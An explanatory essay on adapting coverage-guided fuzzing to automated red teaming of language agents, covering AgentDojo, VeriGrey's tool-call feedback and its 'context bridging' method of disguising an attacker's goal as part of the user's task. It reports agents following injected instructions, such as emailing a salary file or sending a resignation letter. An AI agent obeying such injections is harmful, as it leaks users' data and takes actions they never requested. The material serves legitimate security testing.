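# Using internal execution feedback to guide automated red teaming of language agents

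## Background: testing agents automatically, and how coverage-guided fuzzing works

In automated red teaming, one program, the attacker, tests an AI system, the target, by searching for inputs that make the target do harm. When the target is a language agent, the attacker can use only the outcome of each run, or it can also use a record of which tools the agent called, what the tools returned, and what the agent wrote while working out its next step. Software testers have faced a similar choice for decades. One of their most successful methods, coverage-guided fuzzing, uses a lightweight record of each run to guide the search for inputs, and researchers have begun to adapt it to agents.

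### Agents, and two ways to turn them to harm

A *language agent* is a language model, together with the software around it, that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) contrasts agents with a language model on its own, which takes a question and returns a single reply. An agent repeatedly collects information, picks an action, carries it out, reads the result and changes course if needed. The survey's full loop has eight stages, but simple agents skip planning and self-review and only choose actions, execute them and observe the results.

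A language agent working as an office assistant might have five tools, which let it read email, search files, read a file, send email and transfer money. Its user works in a finance department and has good reason to give it all five. The one outcome the company forbids is information from the salary file reaching anyone outside the company.

When the office assistant goes wrong, it can send a harmful email itself, whereas a chatbot only produces text that somebody still has to act on. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which describes how the company tests its web browser's agent, lists forwarded mail, money transfers and deleted files among the possible consequences. In one demonstration, OpenAI's automated attacker placed a hostile email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent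 came across the email and instead sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation.

That was an *indirect prompt injection*, in which hostile instructions sit in material that the agent reads while doing someone else's task. Such attacks are possible because language models operate on text and, as *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out, have no formal way to tell instructions from data. An outsider who knows the user's email address can reach the office assistant without a password.

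In *direct misuse*, the user is the adversary. For example, someone with proper access asks the agent to commit fraud, and the tester checks whether it refuses. *StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentHarm, a benchmark of openly malicious multi-step tasks in categories such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. An injection test is a little more complicated to score because the agent also has a legitimate job to finish. It can finish the job and resist the attacker, finish the job and also obey the attacker, or neither finish the job nor resist.

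### The red-teaming loop and what the attacker sees

In the basic loop, the attacker proposes an input, a test harness runs the target on it in a sandbox, a check judges the result, and the attacker revises the input. Testers call the check an *oracle*, a term from fuzzing. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han et al., 2018) defines a bug oracle as a program that determines whether a given execution violates a specific security policy. For the office assistant, an oracle might compare everything that leaves the company with the contents of the salary file. A *campaign* is one complete test run with a fixed budget, target and set of starting inputs.

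OpenAI runs a version of this loop with a language model as the attacker, trained by reinforcement learning to improve from its own successes and failures. Before committing to an attack, the attacker sends a candidate injection to a simulator, which plays out how the target would behave and returns the target's full reasoning and actions. The attacker reads these, revises the injection and tries again, several times. As OpenAI notes, this feedback is richer than a single pass/fail signal, but its post gives no measurement of how much the extra detail helped.

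*ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests web agents on nine simulated websites. Its attacker gets feedback on whether the harm occurred and how far the attack progressed, but has no access to the model's parameters or private reasoning. It keeps a pool of past attempts and prioritizes near misses for revision. Across eight agents, it succeeded in 20.4% of attempts, compared with 15.2% for a non-adaptive attacker. Because the comparison is between whole systems, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the progress signals and how much from the rest of the adaptive method.

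*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) gives the fuzzing terms for these levels of access. A *black-box* fuzzer observes only whether the program crashed on each run. A *grey-box* fuzzer also collects intermediate information, such as the branches the program took. A *white-box* fuzzer uses the meaning of the code itself, sometimes with heavy analysis. For agents, black-box search uses only outcomes, grey-box search also uses light records of the run, such as tool calls or visible reasoning, and white-box search uses the model's weights or activations.

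The terms "grey-box" and "white-box" are not used consistently, however. Shahriar and colleagues use "gray-box" for an attacker with partial knowledge of the target, such as its system prompt or its list of tools. Such an attacker might never see a record of a run. OpenAI counts white-box access among its advantages over outsiders, but the loop just described uses traces and would be grey-box in the fuzzing sense. The important distinction for a search is what information it gets back after each attempt.

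### How coverage-guided fuzzing works

Fuzzing began around 1990 with a program that fed streams of random characters to other programs to see which ones broke. Modern fuzzers are less crude. Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury (2017), in *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain*, set out the procedure, with the widely used fuzzer AFL (American Fuzzy Lop) as the model:

1. The tester supplies one or more *seeds*, inputs to start from. For an image library, a valid image file would do. The seeds form the *corpus*.
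2. The fuzzer picks a seed and *mutates* it. AFL flips bits, does small arithmetic on values, and inserts or deletes blocks.
3. The fuzzer runs the program on the mutated input. The program carries *instrumentation*, a few extra instructions at each branch point, which count the jumps between blocks of code.
4. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input as a finding. The crash is the oracle.
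5. If it does not crash, the fuzzer checks *coverage*: did this run do something that no earlier run did? AFL looks for a new jump, or for an old jump that occurred a clearly different number of times. It groups the counts by powers of two, so that two passes through a loop differ from one, while 102 do not differ from 101.
6. An input with new coverage joins the corpus and becomes a seed in its turn. The fuzzer discards the rest and returns to step 2 until the budget runs out.

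LLVM's *libFuzzer*, another standard tool, also tracks which areas of the code a run reaches and mutates its corpus of inputs to reach more.

Steps 4 and 5 serve different purposes. The oracle recognises failures, while the coverage check keeps inputs that reach new parts of the program, even if they haven't caused a failure, because they may be good starting points for finding one. Whether this helps depends on how failures are distributed in the program, as a toy example shows precisely.

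### Why keeping partial progress beats guessing

Suppose a program reads four characters and crashes only on the word "bad!". It checks the second character only if the first is *b*, the third only if the second is *a*, and so on. Each character is one byte, with 256 possible values. A tester who guesses all four at random has one chance in $256^4 = 2^{32}$ of being right, so finding the crash takes about 4.3 billion guesses on average.

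Now let a fuzzer keep its partial successes. Böhme and colleagues assume a simple mutation, which picks one of the four positions at random and puts a random byte there. Starting from a word with the wrong first letter, the chance of getting a *b* in first place is $\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{1}{256} = 2^{-10}$. If an event has probability $p$ on each try, the expected number of tries $E$ satisfies

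$$E = p \cdot 1 + (1-p)(E+1), \qquad \text{so} \qquad E = \frac{1}{p}.$$

The fuzzer therefore needs 1,024 tries on average. The new word takes a branch that no earlier word took, so it enters the corpus, and the fuzzer can start from there. The second letter costs another 1,024 tries, and so do the third and the fourth:

$$4 \times 2^{10} = 4{,}096 \quad \text{against} \quad 2^{32} = 4{,}294{,}967{,}296.$$

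Keeping the progress from each step reduces the work by a factor of $2^{20}$, or about a million, because the difficulties of the steps are then added together rather than multiplied, as they are when everything has to be guessed at once.

The figure of 4,096 is an ideal that assumes the fuzzer always works on the most advanced seed and spends no more mutations on it than necessary. With a fixed allotment of $2^{16}$ mutations per seed, the search takes about 262,000 inputs, which is 64 times as many but still about 16,000 times fewer than guessing needs. The Fuzzing Book's *Greybox Fuzzing* tested a version of the same program, giving each method 30,000 inputs and the seed "good". The black-box fuzzer, which mutated the seed but kept none of the results, got as far as "bo". The grey-box fuzzer kept "bo", then "baof", then "bad4u", so it had three of the four required characters but had not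 yet found the crash.

This would not work if the program compared all four characters in a single operation. Then "bad?" and "good" would take the same branch, the record would not distinguish them, and the fuzzer would have to guess again. Some fuzzers add finer instrumentation for this reason. Feedback of this kind therefore works only if the failure lies at the end of a series of partial steps and the record shows those steps.

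Agents are harder to fuzz. The Fuzzing Book's 30,000 runs took about a third of a second, whereas one run of an agent may need many calls to a large model. An agent can also respond differently to the same input on different days, so an input that gets a step further in one run may not do so in the next.

### Two failed attacks that look the same

Suppose the user asks the office assistant to summarise the morning's unread email. One message, from an outsider, contains an instruction to send out the salary file. In one run, the assistant reads the mail, ignores the instruction and writes the summary. In another run, with a slightly different message, it reads the mail, searches for the salary file, opens it and tries to email it to the outsider. The mail server rejects the attachment as too large, so the assistant gives up on sending it and writes the summary.

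| | Refusal | Near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | read email | read email, search files, read file, send email (error) |
| What the user receives | the summary | the summary |
| What leaves the company | nothing | nothing |
| Oracle | no failure | no failure |

A black-box attacker gets the same answer to both messages, so it has no reason to prefer either. A grey-box attacker also sees that one message led to one tool call and the other to four. It would keep the message that came closer to succeeding, as a fuzzer keeps the input "bad4u".

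The record can also help the attacker revise an attack. After a refusal, the attacker has to find a more persuasive message. After the mail error, persuasion is no longer the problem, and the attacker only has to get around a size limit. Run records are *selection feedback* when they are used to choose which inputs to keep, and *diagnostic feedback* when the attacker reads them to decide what to change. AFL's coverage check is selection feedback, and a fuzzer that flips bits at random could hardly use a diagnosis. OpenAI's attacker uses diagnostic feedback, since it reads the target's trace and rewrites the injection accordingly.

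Such near misses occur in real tests. *The Agent in the Middle* (2026) ran web attacks through three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Grok Build, and used the traces to sort the attacks that failed at the agent into refusals, inputs the agent had made harmless by altering them, and malformed or abandoned calls. Each agent carried through 38 to 40 of the 44 harmful consequences achievable in a common baseline. The agents that resisted more attacks did so because they made more execution errors, not because they were more careful, and similar errors also spoiled legitimate tasks. With only four to six losses per agent, the study cannot rank them, but it does show that a success count alone can be badly misleading about why an attack failed.

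### AgentDojo and the attack success rate

Much of the research on injection uses AgentDojo, a benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues. It simulates four settings (an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank), each with its own tools and data. The office assistant is roughly the workspace agent with access to the bank. Each setting has ordinary user tasks and injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals. Each pairing of a user task with an injection task from the same setting is one test case. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 test cases; *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 pairings.

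The oracle is a short piece of code, written for each goal, that checks the state of the simulated world afterwards, such as whether the email was sent or the money was transferred. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this over a language model judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

The usual score is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attack tasks in which the oracle records success. It depends on how many tries the attacker gets. When Debenedetti and colleagues let the attacker use the best of four phrasings for each case, the rate rose by about ten points with no change in the agent. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a fuzzer for agents that uses sequences of tool calls as its coverage, allows up to 100 runs per campaign and counts an injection task as achieved if any run achieves it, so its percentages are not directly comparable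 with AgentDojo's.

The attack success rate (ASR) also does not count partial progress. One of AgentDojo's travel goals requires the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal details. GPT-4o often did one of the two but never both, so the goal scored 0%. Among 2024 models, the less capable ones tended to look safer, probably in part because they often failed at the attacker's task even when the injection had led them to attempt it. An attacker who saw only the ASR would give up on such targets.

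### More failures, or other failures

Suppose a grey-box campaign against the office assistant finds forty successful injections and a black-box campaign finds ten. If all fifty get the assistant to email the salary file in much the same way, the developer has learned of one vulnerability, and the extra thirty injections are variations on it. If instead one of the forty gets the assistant to write salary figures into the reference line of a bank transfer, that injection is more useful to the developer than the other thirty-nine, which email the file and would all be stopped by a filter on outgoing mail. The filter would miss the bank transfer.

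Counting crashes that a coverage measure classes as unique can greatly overstate the number of bugs found. Klees and colleagues took 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL's coverage measure had classed as unique, applied the developers' later patches to the program, and found that nine patches fixed all of them, an average of over 6,000 "unique" crashes per bug. They also found that AFLFast, Böhme and colleagues' improved version of AFL, produced many more such crashes than AFL but was only slightly more likely to find more distinct bugs in a given run.

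AFLFast changes which seeds the fuzzer works on and for how long, but leaves AFL's mutations alone. By Böhme and colleagues' argument, it can therefore find exactly the same vulnerabilities as AFL given unlimited time, only sooner. Yet in 24 hours it exposed three that AFL did not. Any claim that one search finds failures that another misses is in this sense relative to the testing budget, and budgets for testing agents are small.

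The argument also assumes that feedback decides only which inputs to keep. This is true of selection feedback, but may not be true of all feedback in agent testing. An attacker that reads the mail server's error and rewrites its message in response is using feedback to change the mutation itself, and may produce inputs that a blind attacker would almost never write. This gives some reason to expect diagnostic feedback to widen the range of failures found, and selection feedback mainly to speed up their discovery. Checking this experimentally requires a formal test of whether the failures differ in kind, not just a count of successes, and a way of sorting failures that does not simply reuse the record that steered the search.

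## Choosing what to record and what counts as new behaviour

Before a campaign starts, the tester has to decide what to record from each run and how to simplify that record so a program can check whether the run did anything new. These choices determine which inputs the attacker keeps, and therefore which failures it is likely to find.

### What each signal can distinguish

Suppose the office-assistant example includes a third run, an oversight, alongside the refusal and the near miss. In both the refusal and the oversight, the assistant reads the mail and writes the summary. Its written reasoning identifies the outsider's instruction as an attack in the refusal, but never mentions the instruction in the oversight. A more conspicuous message might help the attacker after an oversight, but would probably make matters worse after a refusal.

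| Signal | What it separates in the example | Who can record it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | nothing | anyone who can observe the harm | writing the oracle |
| Graded score | the near miss from the other two, if opening the salary file earns points | whoever can see the steps | a scale for each goal, or a judge model for each run |
| Reply text | nothing, since the user gets the same summary | the user | comparing texts whose wording varies by chance |
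| Tool-call sequence | the near miss (four calls) from the other two (one call) | whoever runs the software around the model | a little logging code |
| Trajectory without reasoning | the same, and why the near miss failed | whoever runs that software | long logs, possibly with confidential data in them |
| Reasoning trace | the refusal from the oversight | whoever the model's provider allows | more text to read, and doubt about its truthfulness |
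| Activations | possibly even runs with identical text | whoever holds the weights | huge records with no obvious units |

An outside attacker may learn only that an email arrived. A developer testing its own agent can record everything in the table except the last row, which also requires the model's weights. Shahriar and colleagues found that most of the attacks in their survey succeed with black-box access, so a richer record is worth collecting only if it leads to failures that an outcome-only search would miss, or to the same failures in fewer runs.

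Of the options in the table, tool calls give the most useful information for the effort of recording them. VeriGrey, a fuzzer by Zhang and colleagues, relies on them. It wraps each tool in a layer that logs the tool's name and arguments, then runs the tool as usual. In Python, this takes about one extra line at each point where the agent calls a tool.

A graded score is easy for an attacker to use, but somebody has to draw up the scale and see the agent's steps to award points. Suppose the scale gives one point for opening the salary file, another for addressing a message to the outsider and a third for sending it. A run that opens the file and copies salary figures into a bank transfer then earns only one point, however close it comes to leaking them. Such a score steers the search towards failures the tester has already imagined. Coverage is more open-ended because it rewards any new behaviour,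 including harmless behaviour.

### Selecting inputs and explaining failures

Selection and diagnosis require different kinds of record. A program selects runs by comparing each one with all the earlier ones, so the record must consist of units that either match or don't, but it doesn't have to be readable. AFL's table of branch counts is excellent for selection, though a person would learn almost nothing from it about why an input failed. For diagnosis, the attacker needs a record that it can read and that contains the cause of the failure. The mail server's error message is ideal for this, but it is only one string among many and gives a program little to compare.

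Unlike a classical fuzzer, a language-model attacker can use one record both to select inputs and to guide how it rewrites them. VeriGrey, for instance, uses the list of tool calls to decide which injections to keep, and also shows it to the model that rewrites them. Switching the record off in an experiment removes both uses, so the resulting drop in success can't be attributed to either one alone.

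The two uses may also conflict, because diagnosis can keep an attacker on the route it has already started down. An attacker that reads the mail error will probably look for a way around the size limit, and if it finds one, the result is another emailed salary file. An attacker that selects for novelty would also keep a run in which the assistant used the banking tool instead.

### Coverage as a map from runs to features

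To select for novelty, the tester needs a definition of "new". Wang, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Be Sensitive and Collaborative*, define a coverage metric as a function that takes a program and an input and returns a measurement. For an ordinary program, the input usually settles what happens. An agent may behave differently when it gets the same input twice, so for agents it is better to start from the trajectory. Let $F$ be a set of features that a run may or may not have, and let the map $\varphi$ assign to each trajectory $\tau$ the features it has, so that $\varphi(\tau) \subseteq F$. After $n$ runs, the coverage is

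$$C_n = \varphi(\tau_1) \cup \varphi(\tau_2) \cup \dots \cup \varphi(\tau_n),$$

and the next run counts as new behaviour if $\varphi(\tau_{n+1})$ contains anything outside $C_n$.

The choice of $\varphi$ sets the grain of the search. Here are three maps for the office assistant:

- **Set of tools.** Each tool is a feature, so there are five.
- **Consecutive pairs.** Each pair of neighbouring steps is a feature, with the start and end of the run counting as steps. That makes 25 pairs of tools, five ways to start, five ways to end and one run with no calls at all, or 36 features.
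- **Sequences with arguments.** Each complete list of calls, with its arguments, is a feature of its own. Even without arguments, five tools allow 19,530 different sequences of one to six calls. With arguments there is no limit.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail and pay any invoices due. The attacker makes six attempts, and none leaks anything.

| Run | What the assistant does | Tools | Pairs | Sequences with arguments |
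|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads the mail | new | new | new |
| 2 | reads the mail, searches for the salary file, reads it, tries to email it, gets an error | new | new | new |
| 3 | reads the mail, searches for an invoice, reads it, pays it | new | new | new |
| 4 | as run 2, with a different search phrase | old | old | new |
| 5 | as run 2, then rereads the file and tries to email it again, with the same error | old | new | new |
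| 6 | reads the mail, searches for the salary file, reads it, puts a salary in the reference line of a transfer, which the bank rejects | old | old | new |

With tools as features, coverage is complete after three runs and gives the attacker no further guidance. With pairs, coverage keeps growing a little longer, and run 5 counts as new because the assistant goes back to the file after an error. But the attacker still discards run 6, because its calls came in the same order as in the harmless payment of run 3. Run 6 was probably the best seed of the six, since it was one step short of a leak that a filter on outgoing mail would not catch.

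When arguments count, the attacker keeps run 6, but it also keeps run 4, which adds only a new search phrase. Since the agent may phrase its searches differently each time, even an exact repeat of an earlier input can count as new, and the attacker could end up keeping every run instead of selecting among them.

The tester can take a middle course by replacing each argument with a category, such as whether a file holds salaries or whether a recipient is outside the company. Combined with pairs, this makes run 6 new, because reading a salary file had never led to a bank transfer, while run 4 stays old. But it works because the tester already knows that salaries matter, so the coverage map now contains part of the oracle. The tester would again miss a leak of some other kind of data.

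### How fuzzers fare with coarse and fine maps

*Reinforcement Learning-based Hierarchical Seed Scheduling for Greybox Fuzzing* (Wang, Song and Yin, 2021) uses a small maze game to show the problem with a coarse map. The player types a string of moves, and the program has one branch for each direction and one for an invalid key. Five one-letter inputs take all five branches. After that, a fuzzer that records only branch coverage discards inputs that get further through the maze, so it has almost no chance of reaching the end. A fuzzer that also records which maze cells the program looks up in memory can keep those inputs and win.

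However, a finer map sometimes leads to fewer crashes. Wang and colleagues call one metric *more sensitive* than another if it separates every pair of runs that the other separates, and some that the other does not. They added six metrics to AFL, all more sensitive than its usual branch coverage, and compared them with branch coverage on 205 small programs from a DARPA hacking contest, each with one vulnerability. With branch coverage, AFL crashed about 89 programs on average. It crashed more with metrics that also recorded the preceding few branches, or the chain of function calls that led to a branch. It crashed the fewest with the metric that recorded every memory address read or written. That metric made AFL keep far too many seeds. On one utility in another test set, AFL kept 16,372 seeds with it, compared with 208 with branch coverage.

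Wang and colleagues then traced each crash back through its chain of seeds to see whether another metric would have discarded a seed the crash depended on. With the memory metric, they crashed three programs that they had missed with branch coverage, and for two of those, branch coverage would have discarded a necessary seed. With branch coverage, they crashed 15 programs that they had missed with the memory metric, but the memory metric would have kept every seed in those chains. Those 15 misses must therefore have come from bad luck or, more likely, from spreading the available time over too many seeds.

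Each program has one vulnerability, so these counts are of distinct bugs, and a further experiment by Wang and colleagues helps show whether internal records lead to different failures. They ran 14 copies of the fuzzer in parallel. When all 14 used branch coverage, the copies crashed 94 programs. When two copies used each of the seven metrics, they crashed 109, or 110 if they also shared seeds. With the same number of copies and the same running time, using all seven metrics found bugs that branch coverage alone did not.

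To manage the flood of seeds, Wang, Song and Yin's fuzzer, AFL-HIER, groups them by the functions they reach, then by the branches they take, and finally by how close the two sides of each comparison came to matching. It chooses a group before it chooses a seed, so many nearly identical seeds can't crowd out an unusual one. In two-hour campaigns on 180 of the contest programs, it crashed 77 on average, against 64 for AFL. With the same fine-grained comparison metric but no grouping, the fuzzer crashed 62. Over ten rounds, this ungrouped version missed 16 programs that AFL crashed, but it crashed 11 that AFL never did. The benefit of grouping was less consistent on larger, real-world programs, where it improved coverage over the baseline on only 10 of 20.

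For the office assistant, the layers could be the three maps above. The problem is worse for agents, though, because a campaign may have only 100 runs. If every run joins the corpus, each seed gets about one mutation, so the attacker never works on any seed for long. A budget this small favours fairly coarse maps, or fine maps with coarse groups above them.

### Where code coverage still helps

A tester could measure which branches of the agent's own code each run takes, instead of designing a map for agents. Zhang and colleagues explain that this records little of what matters, because the decision to read a file or write one happens inside the model. These are very different acts, but the agent may run the same surrounding code for both. Instrumenting the model's code would not help much, since a neural network performs largely the same operations whatever its input. The office assistant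 runs the same code whether it emails the salary file to an outsider or to the finance director.

Code-level records are still useful for finding ordinary bugs in the software around the model. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, look for *taint-style* vulnerabilities, in which text from a user passes through the model and reaches a dangerous operation, such as running code or querying a database, without adequate checks. Their tool, AgentFuzz, starts from each dangerous operation and works backwards through the code to find the functions that lead to it. A language model writes a request that might trigger those functions, and AgentFuzz gives each request a score:

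$$\text{score} = \alpha S + \beta D - P.$$

$D$ rises as the run gets closer in the code to the dangerous operation. $P$ is a penalty for requests the fuzzer has already chosen often. $S$ is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how well the names of the functions that ran match those on the route to the operation. The score includes $S$ because distance in the code can mislead. In one example, an agent has two search tools that are equally far from the vulnerable tool in the code, but one has nearly the same purpose as the vulnerable tool, so a request that triggers it probably needs only a small change to reach the vulnerable tool.

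After the score selects requests, the trace helps repair them. A language model uses the record of which functions ran to rewrite the request so that it reaches the right tool. If the right tool ran but a check stopped it, a constraint solver finds a value that would pass. AgentFuzz found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 14 of 20 open-source agents. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) applied the same general approach to agents that can exhaust a machine's resources, and found 36 unknown vulnerabilities in 16 of 20 agents.

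These results are impressive, but they concern flaws that a programmer can fix in a particular place in the code. There may be no such place when the assistant emails salaries to the wrong person.

### The warning from neuron coverage

Researchers who tested image classifiers had already met the problem that code coverage says little about a neural network, and they tried to solve it by looking inside. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold $t$. For a set of inputs $X$ and a set of neurons $N$,

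$$\text{NC}(X) = \frac{|\{\,n \in N : \text{output}(n, x) > t \text{ for some } x \in X\,\}|}{|N|}.$$

This looked like a natural counterpart of branch coverage. The 10,000 test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, which seemed to leave plenty to explore. But the test set for a malware detector covered 100%, and the measure can give no further guidance after that. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs came close to full coverage, and reports that unusual behaviour remained to be found afterwards. Coverage of the office assistant's five tools likewise reached its maximum long before the tester ran out of failures to find.

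The analogy with code is also weak because a neuron, unlike a branch, usually has no separate job. A programmer writes a branch to handle a particular case, so leaving the branch untested leaves that case untested. What a network does depends on many neurons together.

Coverage-guided testers have found faults in neural networks, but *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that coverage probably contributed little to their success. The testers were also searching for adversarial inputs, which are altered so that the network gets them wrong, and such inputs exist almost everywhere in the space that the criteria divide up. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the value of coverage more directly by giving existing attack algorithms an extra term that rewards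 higher neuron coverage. The resulting tests detected fewer defects, looked less natural and pushed the networks' predictions more strongly towards particular answers. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) revisited a similar finding by Yan and colleagues, that coverage-driven search was worse than a gradient-based attack both at uncovering defects and at making models more robust.

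Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) tried to repair neuron coverage in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, proposing a criterion based on the distribution of outputs in a whole layer. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) critically reviews that proposal and reports its own experiments, so the debate continues.

Agent testers could easily repeat the mistake of crediting a coverage map for failures the attacker would have found without it. An attacker built on a capable language model will find some failures under almost any map, including a useless one. To show that the map helped, a tester has to keep the same attacker and budget and replace only the map, preferably with random selection. Testers would also be unwise to treat high coverage as a goal in itself, since Harel-Canada and colleagues increased coverage and got worse tests.

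### Activations of language models

*Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates the older neuron coverage criteria on language models and separates three questions: whether test sets with high coverage reveal more errors, whether they are more diverse, and whether coverage helps generate better inputs. Only the third question concerns guiding a search, and a measure could do well on the first two without being useful for that.

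*RACC* (2026) argues that the older criteria take too much computation on large language models. It bases coverage on a small number of directions in the model's hidden states that earlier research had linked to safety concepts. These directions are a much better motivated choice than a list of neurons. But the approach has the same weakness as sorting the office assistant's files into categories, because it is least likely to register a failure that involves none of the chosen concepts.

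Activations can also provide a graded score even when the target's own are unavailable. In *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to predict from an open model's activations whether an injection would succeed, then used its score to decide which small changes in wording to accept. The search never queried the target, and its injections succeeded 49.6% of the time across five models. However, two of the five had also served as the open model and two more were earlier versions of those, so GPT-4o-mini was the only target not closely related to an open model used in the search. The tests also involved applications that answer a single message, whereas a tester of agents would have to decide how to combine activations from many model calls in one run.

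All of this involves choosing what to record, because raw activations are just numbers that an attacker can't read. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread lists *Activation Oracles* (2025), a project that trained language models to answer questions about their own activations in plain language. If such answers prove reliable, an attacker could use them to check whether the office assistant had detected a hostile instruction even when neither its actions nor its written reasoning showed it.

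## Tool calls and trajectories as feedback

VeriGrey, which Zhang and colleagues published in March 2026, closely adapts AFL to language agents, using tool calls in place of branches. Other automated attackers read whole trajectories. Success rates alone can't show whether this feedback helps, because each system also introduces new ways of writing attacks. Better evidence comes from *ablations*, in which researchers switch off one part of a system and measure how much worse it does.

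### How VeriGrey works

A VeriGrey campaign has one user task and several goals for the attacker. For the office assistant, the user's task might be a summary of the morning's mail, and the attacker's goals might be to leak the salary file and to pay a false invoice. The campaign runs as follows:

1. VeriGrey starts logging the agent's tool calls, including their arguments.
2. For each goal, it writes a seed by inserting the goal into a standard injection template. It runs the agent on each seed and stores the sequence of calls.
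3. It picks a seed and sets its *energy*, the number of variants to make from it. The seed earns one variant if it led the agent to use a new tool, one if it led to a new transition between two calls, and one if the sequence as a whole was new.
4. A language model writes the variants.
5. VeriGrey runs the agent on each variant. If the agent carries out the attacker's goal, VeriGrey saves the injection as a finding. If not, but the agent makes a sequence of calls that no earlier run produced, the injection joins the corpus.
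6. The fuzzer returns to step 3 until the agent has carried out every goal or the budget of 100 runs is gone.

Apart from step 4, this is much like AFL's loop. Random changes to a sentence would mostly produce nonsense, so VeriGrey has a language model rewrite the injection. The prompt includes the attacker's goal, the old injection, the tool calls that followed it and a guess at the user's task. It instructs the model to make the attacker's goal look like a necessary step in the user's task, a method that Zhang and colleagues call *context bridging*. It also instructs the model to use the tool calls to decide what to change, improving the pretext if the agent never strayed from the user's task and adding more detailed directions if the agent started on the attacker's goal but got stuck.

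The log records the tool calls but not the tools' outputs. After the near miss with the salary file, VeriGrey's attacker would see that the assistant had tried to email the file and that the attack had failed. It would not see the mail server's error message about the attachment's size, so it would have to guess why the attack failed.

### How much of the gain comes from feedback

Zhang and colleagues ran 582 campaigns, one for each combination of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, three models and two methods. A campaign had 8.7 goals on average. The score is the share of goals that the agent carried out at least once within the 100 runs.

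| Model | Black-box baseline | VeriGrey | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% | 10.6 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% | 14.1 |

In each campaign the same model powered both the attacker and the target, so the smaller gain on Gemini could mean that Gemini resists injections better or that it writes weaker ones.

These differences reflect the combined effect of feedback and context bridging, since VeriGrey has both and the baseline has neither. The baseline, which Zhang and colleagues modelled on an earlier black-box tool called AgentVigil, ignores tool calls, keeps every injection and mutates each one once. To mutate an injection, it asks a language model for a new one based on the old one.

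The ablation, which covers only GPT-4.1, switches them off one at a time. Putting its results next to the baseline's gives all four combinations:

| Version | All goals | Hard goals |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (the baseline) | 37.7% | 11.3% |
| Tool-call feedback only | 44.0% | 13.4% |
| Context bridging only | 59.6% | 21.6% |
| Both (VeriGrey) | 70.7% | 43.3% |

Removing the feedback lowered VeriGrey's rate by 11.1 points. Removing context bridging lowered it by 26.7 points according to the rates in the table, although Zhang and colleagues report the difference as 25.8. Context bridging, the better mutation method, therefore accounts for more of VeriGrey's advantage than the feedback does. Even without feedback, VeriGrey beat the baseline by 21.9 points.

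Feedback and context bridging seem to depend on each other on hard goals, which take more steps or more sensitive actions. Feedback added 21.7 points when the attacker also had context bridging, but only 2.1 when it didn't. The second figure is rougher because the baseline was a separate tool, and its instructions to the mutating model may have differed in other ways. Feedback likely adds less without context bridging because an agent does much the same thing every time it refuses. In the office assistant's log, a refusal is a single call to read the mail, whatever the injection said. The log begins to vary only once an injection gets the assistant to try something, and from then on the attacker can learn more from a long task than a short one.

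Zhang and colleagues ran each combination of user task and version once. Averaging over 97 campaigns reduces much of the random variation, but campaigns in the same AgentDojo setting share their goals, so they are not independent. VeriGrey's case studies on two real agents, Gemini CLI and OpenClaw, include no such ablation.

Some defences also reduce the advantage. On a random third of the tasks, Zhang and colleagues repeated the user's request to the agent after every tool call. The baseline's success fell from 41.2% to 17.4%, while VeriGrey's fell only from 69.7% to 65.2%. But when they restricted the agent in advance to the tools it needed for the user's task, VeriGrey's success fell to 17.4% and the baseline's to 12.8%, since feedback cannot guide an attacker to a tool the agent no longer has.

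### What selection adds when arguments count

The 11.1 points can't be attributed to selection alone, because the ablation appears to remove selection, diagnosis and the energy rule together. Zhang and colleagues say the version without feedback uses no feedback from tool calls at all. Taken literally, this means that the mutating model no longer sees the old calls either, although they specify only the changes to selection.

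The rule for keeping injections may not contribute much. VeriGrey compares whole sequences, including arguments, so a new search phrase alone makes a sequence count as new, as in the earlier example with six runs. An injection that gets the agent to do anything beyond the user's task will therefore nearly always join the corpus, whether or not the agent got further than before. The version without feedback also keeps all of those injections.

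The rule can still discard repeated refusals. If the office assistant again reads the mail with the same call and writes the summary, the sequence has been seen before and the rule discards the injection. Filtering out these repeats is useful, but it only requires knowing whether the agent did anything unusual, which is far less information than the full sequence contains. The rule also fails when the user's task involves free text, such as a reply to a colleague, because every refusal may then produce a new sequence.

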